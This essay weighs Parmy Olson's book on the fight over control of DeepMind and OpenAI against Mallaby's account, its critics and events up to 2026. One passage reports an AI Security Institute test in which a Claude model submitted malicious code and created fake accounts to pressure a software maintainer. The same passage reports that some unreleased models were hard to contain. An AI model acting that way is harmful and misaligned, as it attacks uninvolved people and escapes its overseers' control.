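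The talks ended in April 2021, and Olson reported it in The Wall Street Journal the following month. The Journal's podcast about the story, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, called the news exclusive. *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also credits the Journal with breaking it. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), Olson's article mentioned a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, and said that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. Under the earlier plan, outsiders would have controlled Google's use of AGI.

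DeepMind replied by praising the partnership and acknowledging that it had discussed different structures within Alphabet over the years, according to The Verge Today's *There are long-running tensions between DeepMind and the mothership*. It would be unlikely to acknowledge this if it wanted to deny the story, so Olson had the main fact right in 2021, and the book adds the detail.

### What Mallaby confirms and corrects

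The journalist and historian of finance Sebastian Mallaby tells the same story from much closer to Hassabis in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. *Book review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the book "a very good history of DeepMind".

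Mallaby confirms the core of Olson's account. He also describes a board with nine seats and a term sheet, which he dates to 2016. Olson says that at the time of the plan Pichai was Google's head of products and Page was chief executive of Alphabet, but the two men never held those jobs at the same time. Pichai took over Google when Page moved up to Alphabet in 2015. If Pichai signed in 2016, he did so as head of Google, so Hassabis had good reason to be impressed.

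Mallaby is also firmer about why the plan failed. Olson could only suppose that Pichai was reluctant to help such a valuable unit leave. In Mallaby's account, Pichai resisted once AI had become central to Google's products. The timing makes sense, since 2016 was also the year Pichai began to describe Google as an AI-first company. He may have signed in good faith, but what he had agreed to give away was worth much more a few years later. This fits Olson's view that business interests, more than anyone's intentions, defeated the founders.

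Mallaby's account adds two details, the code name Project Mario and a $1 billion pledge from Hoffman. Olson knew the plan only as "GIC", for "global interest company". The pledge shows that the founders had a possible source of money besides Google. But it was at most a tenth of what Olson says Google had promised, so the founders still could not have replaced Google's money, let alone its computers. The pledge also changes how Hoffman's peacemaking in 2017 looks, because he had a stake in both laboratories.

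Hassabis spoke to both Olson and Mallaby, so their books are not fully independent sources. Mallaby had long access to Hassabis and can report what he thought, but Hassabis may, in hindsight, make his choices seem more consistent than they were. Olson relied more on former employees, who saw less of the negotiations but had less need to justify the outcome. The two accounts agree on the term sheet and the make-up of the board, so there is little reason to doubt them on those points.

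### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Hassabis told Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures", and he now thinks it matters more to take part in the decisions. He spent years negotiating over boards and trustees, but Olson's book suggests that he never had much faith in them. The ethics board was Suleyman's idea, and Hassabis opposed it at first. He told Olson that when AGI came close he would stop improving the system and call in the world's best scientists, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, to study it, like the Avengers assembling. Suleyman thought this relied too much on theory, and that AI would be safe only if people governed it properly.

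The LessWrong review points to another reason Hassabis may have wanted to be involved in decisions. Mallaby portrays him as identifying both as a pure scientist and with Ender Wiggin, the science-fiction boy commander on whom the fate of humanity depends. Someone who expects to play that role will naturally care more about being present when decisions are made than about who can overrule him.

Some evidence supports him. OpenAI's directors had ample formal power in November 2023, and it did them little good. But by Olson's argument, a company's owner controls who gets a seat at the table, and DeepMind's history shows how quickly the value of that seat can change. Hassabis's seat was worth less after Page, his protector, stepped down. Even before Hassabis changed roles in 2026, Google had been moving reporting lines away from him, according to an engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models,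 missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google disputes that power was shifting to its California headquarters and says DeepMind will keep its autonomy in research.

The promise about military use is a harder case for Hassabis. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, says that Alex Turner tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Turner failed and resigned. Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, and he was still involved in Google's decisions. A board with legal powers might also have given way, but Google would at least have had to overrule it.

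Hassabis still supports some outside control. According to the same commentary, he wants a standards body within the US government to govern every company that builds the most advanced models. Google could not cancel this governance structure as it did the ethics board.

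## Does the argument stand up to its critics and to later events?

In his Los Angeles Times review, *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Michael Hiltzik praised Olson for reporting a business battle while it was still going on, but thought her "overly captivated" by AI. He suspected that the technology might fizzle out, and compared it to the dot-com boom of the 1990s and to cryptocurrency. In his view, chatbots only recombine what people have already written, and they produce generic text such as press releases and greeting-card verse. If he were right, the book's argument would fail, because it hardly matters who controls a technology that does not work.

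By late 2026 it was clear that AI had not fizzled out. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of the six recent models it tested met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task.

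Hiltzik could still be right about the investors. Many people lost money in the dot-com crash even though the internet kept growing. A similar crash would not weaken Olson's argument, because the richest companies would be the most likely to survive it.

He also makes her sound more credulous than she is. She told Hendrix about a source raised as a Southern Baptist who called AGI "rapture for nerds", and about DeepMind managers who thought they could soon stop raising money because AGI would abolish the economy. She also said that today's systems "probably aren't really artificial intelligence", which looks too sceptical after the events of 2026.

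### The ethics researchers

Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier, called it superlative business writing but found the ethical questions "all but absent from the core narrative". He wanted more about governments and the badly paid workers who label training data, and he said Olson never asks whether generative AI is worth having. When the host of Keen On America raised a similar criticism, Olson pointed to the ethics section in the middle of the book and the polemic at the end, and said she had almost worried about pushing too hard.

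Much of that material concerns *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned about the race to build ever larger language models. Training them takes a great deal of energy. Text from the internet over-represents the people who write most there, so a model picks up their prejudices, and the collections are too big for anyone to check. Like a parrot, the model produces fluent sentences from patterns of words without understanding them, but readers assume that somebody means what they are reading. This makes it a good tool for spreading misinformation. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider the costs first, choose and document their data carefully, and pursue research that did not depend on model size.

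The warnings about training data in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" have held up better than its comparison of language models to parrots. A program that only repeated patterns of words would hardly have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a model that can prove theorems can still have learned prejudices from its training data.

Two of the four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how they lost their jobs. The paper had passed Google's internal review when, in November 2020, an executive told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Her manager was allowed to read her the objections but not to send them. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise leave once her team was settled.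 She also emailed a group of colleagues, accusing Google of silencing marginalized people. Google ended her employment at once and maintains that she resigned. Mitchell then used a script to collect notes about alleged discrimination from her work email, and Google fired her in February 2021 for taking confidential documents, among other things.

In Olson's summary of the book, anyone at Google who doubted that bigger was better had to leave. This summary omits Google's own explanations and the quarrel over discrimination. Olson also told Hendrix that the dismissals came a few months after the paper, but both women had gone before it was published. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru lost her job nine days before the conference accepted the paper. The correct order helps Olson's case, because Google acted before the conference had decided whether the work was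 good enough.

### The figure of 66%

Olson writes in her summary that 66% of AI papers in 2022 had ties to big technology companies. On Keen On America, she went further and said that Big Tech completely funds academic AI research.

The figure almost certainly comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), a study of 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The share of papers with an author employed by a Big Tech company or funding from one rose from 21% in the earlier two years to 66% in the later two. So the 66% describes a few dozen very influential papers from 2018 and 2019, and 2022 is only the year the final version of the study appeared.

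Wider counts give much lower figures. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) covers language research, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers nearly 50,000 papers from ten conferences.

| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | Most cited at NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 and 2019 | Big Tech author or funding | 66% |
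| Birhane and colleagues | The same papers | Big Tech author | 47% |
| *The Elephant in the Room* | EMNLP, a conference on language, 2019–2021 | Author at one of the 100 largest technology companies | About 25% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten leading conferences, 2018–2022 | Funding that the authors acknowledge | 10% |

The last figure is a minimum, since authors do not always acknowledge funding. But even when company authors are counted, companies took part in only a small minority of all AI papers up to 2025, according to Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*. Big Tech does not pay for the whole field. Its influence is greatest among the papers that other researchers read and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

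Birhane and colleagues give better support to another of Olson's complaints, that AI researchers measure success by capability and neglect fairness. Of the 100 papers they examined, 96 appealed to performance and 98 mentioned no possible harm.

Olson adds that some academics compare Big Tech's methods to Big Tobacco's. The comparison comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which found that from 2015 to 2019 all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS had an organizer from Big Tech. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Google had also sponsored FAccT, a conference on fairness, in each of the three years the study covered. Yet FAccT published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Sponsorship did not protect Google from criticism there, and Google's power to punish the critics came from its role as an employer.

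### Present harms and catastrophe

Price (2024), in *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*, complains that Olson does take an ethical position, but the wrong one. He reads her as saying that anyone who fears a disaster caused by AI is either a crank or a cynic trying to draw attention away from racial and gender bias.

Putting present harms first makes sense because their victims already exist, and researchers can measure the damage and test remedies. Talk of catastrophe can also be useful to a company, since a product that might end civilisation sounds very powerful. Hiltzik, who disagrees with Olson about much else, agrees with her here and says such warnings distract from copyright infringement and chatbots that make things up. In her review, Wendy Grossman highlights the point that researchers who study present harms get 1% or less of the funding that goes to the safety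 of future superintelligence. Gebru told Simonite, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and was worried instead about groupthink and arrogance among the people building them.

Price replies that people can worry about both bias and catastrophic risks from AI. He considers bias an important problem, but says it has no bearing on whether an AI system might attack a power grid. He adds that nobody fully understands why large language models behave as they do. He also quotes a July 2014 tweet in which Altman called AI "either the best or the worst thing ever", written before Altman had an AI company to promote. Olson told Keen On America that Musk "truly is worried" about AI as an existential risk, so she does not think all such fears are a sales technique.

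The evidence for Price's side is much stronger now than it was in 2024. In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have been using quite the same system. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests.

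None of this shows that AI will destroy humanity, but it makes "science fiction" a poor description of the problem. Olson's ranking of the risks also weakens her own thesis about control. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board because they thought AGI would be too dangerous for one company to control. If that danger is a distraction, the loss of the board matters less.

### OpenAI has more than one patron

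Olson told Keen On America that OpenAI and DeepMind ended up as "de facto product arms" of Microsoft and Google. She has since written a new preface for the updated paperback, which Pan Macmillan published in August 2025, but the events that best test her claim happened after that.

Price had already pointed out that OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, was never sold. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Later investment has diluted these stakes. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, so it formally keeps control. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's board seems unlikely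 to overrule the corporation's.

Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies loosened these terms in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. By then OpenAI had also raised tens of billions of dollars from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

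OpenAI is far from being anyone's product arm. It competes with Microsoft for customers and can use competition between its suppliers to bargain with them. Olson's argument about OpenAI's original purpose is better supported. The company removed its cap on profits because investors wanted ordinary shares.

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, claiming they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict leaves OpenAI's structure in place but does not settle whether adopting it was a betrayal.

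### DeepMind loses its founder as chief executive

DeepMind fits the thesis much better. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Hassabis gave up running DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now leads it as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. Hassabis also reported to Pichai, but DeepMind is no longer run by one of the founders who tried to take it out of Google.

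Hassabis wrote to his staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He had told Olson that he would pause at this point, but somebody else now runs the daily work, under orders to speed up. Pichai said that Google had to accelerate, and Kavukcuoglu stressed the plans for Gemini, Google's main AI model, whose latest version was months late.

Olson did not expect Hassabis to hand over the laboratory he built. In November 2024 she told Keen On America that former DeepMind and Google executives thought he might become Google's next chief executive. He is now Alphabet's chief scientist and still leads Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company. This is not simply a defeat, since he may have more time for the science that drew him to AI. He has also kept the goals he built the laboratory to pursue, which Olson says faded.

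The same reorganization produced a very good example to support her argument. Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving head of AI research, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that it might make decisions against its purest financial interests, which is harder at a public company like Google. But Google is one of Discovery Loop's investors and will supply its cloud computing.

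### Anthropic goes public

On Olson's account, a company that needs as much money and computing power as OpenAI should end up under a technology giant. Anthropic did not, and instead listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

Anthropic relied on Big Tech to get there. Amazon and Google each invested billions of dollars in it and sell it computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised it up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. These companies profit when Anthropic grows, and they could severely hamper it by withholding chips. In that sense Big Tech has influence over Anthropic, as it does over DeepMind and OpenAI. But Anthropic's suppliers are rivals, and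 none of them can dictate to it as Google can to DeepMind. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no votes or board seats.

Olson's point about shareholders' appetite for growth may prove more relevant to Anthropic than her argument about Big Tech, because Anthropic now has public shareholders. It too is a public benefit corporation, and it gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to choose most of its directors. That arrangement will be tested if Anthropic ever has to hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous. The company told Axios that it may slow down or hold back, but it has not yet shown what it would do when investors object.

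### Oversight since 2024

Olson's claim that the European Union's AI Act was the only law on AI was already too broad in 2024, because China had introduced rules for generative AI in 2023. Dialogue Review's *Supreme power* criticizes the book for paying little attention to China, an omission that led to this mistake.

The law has also changed. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, but the EU has postponed many rules on high-risk uses until December 2027. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US federal government still relies mainly on promises. In December 2026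 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

So Olson's phrase "a complete lack of oversight" is no longer accurate. But most of these rules require companies to disclose information and manage certain risks, and don't change who has the final say over AI. Olson had more hope for antitrust law. She told Hendrix that a court might break up Google and that this could make the market more competitive. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with Google's search engine.
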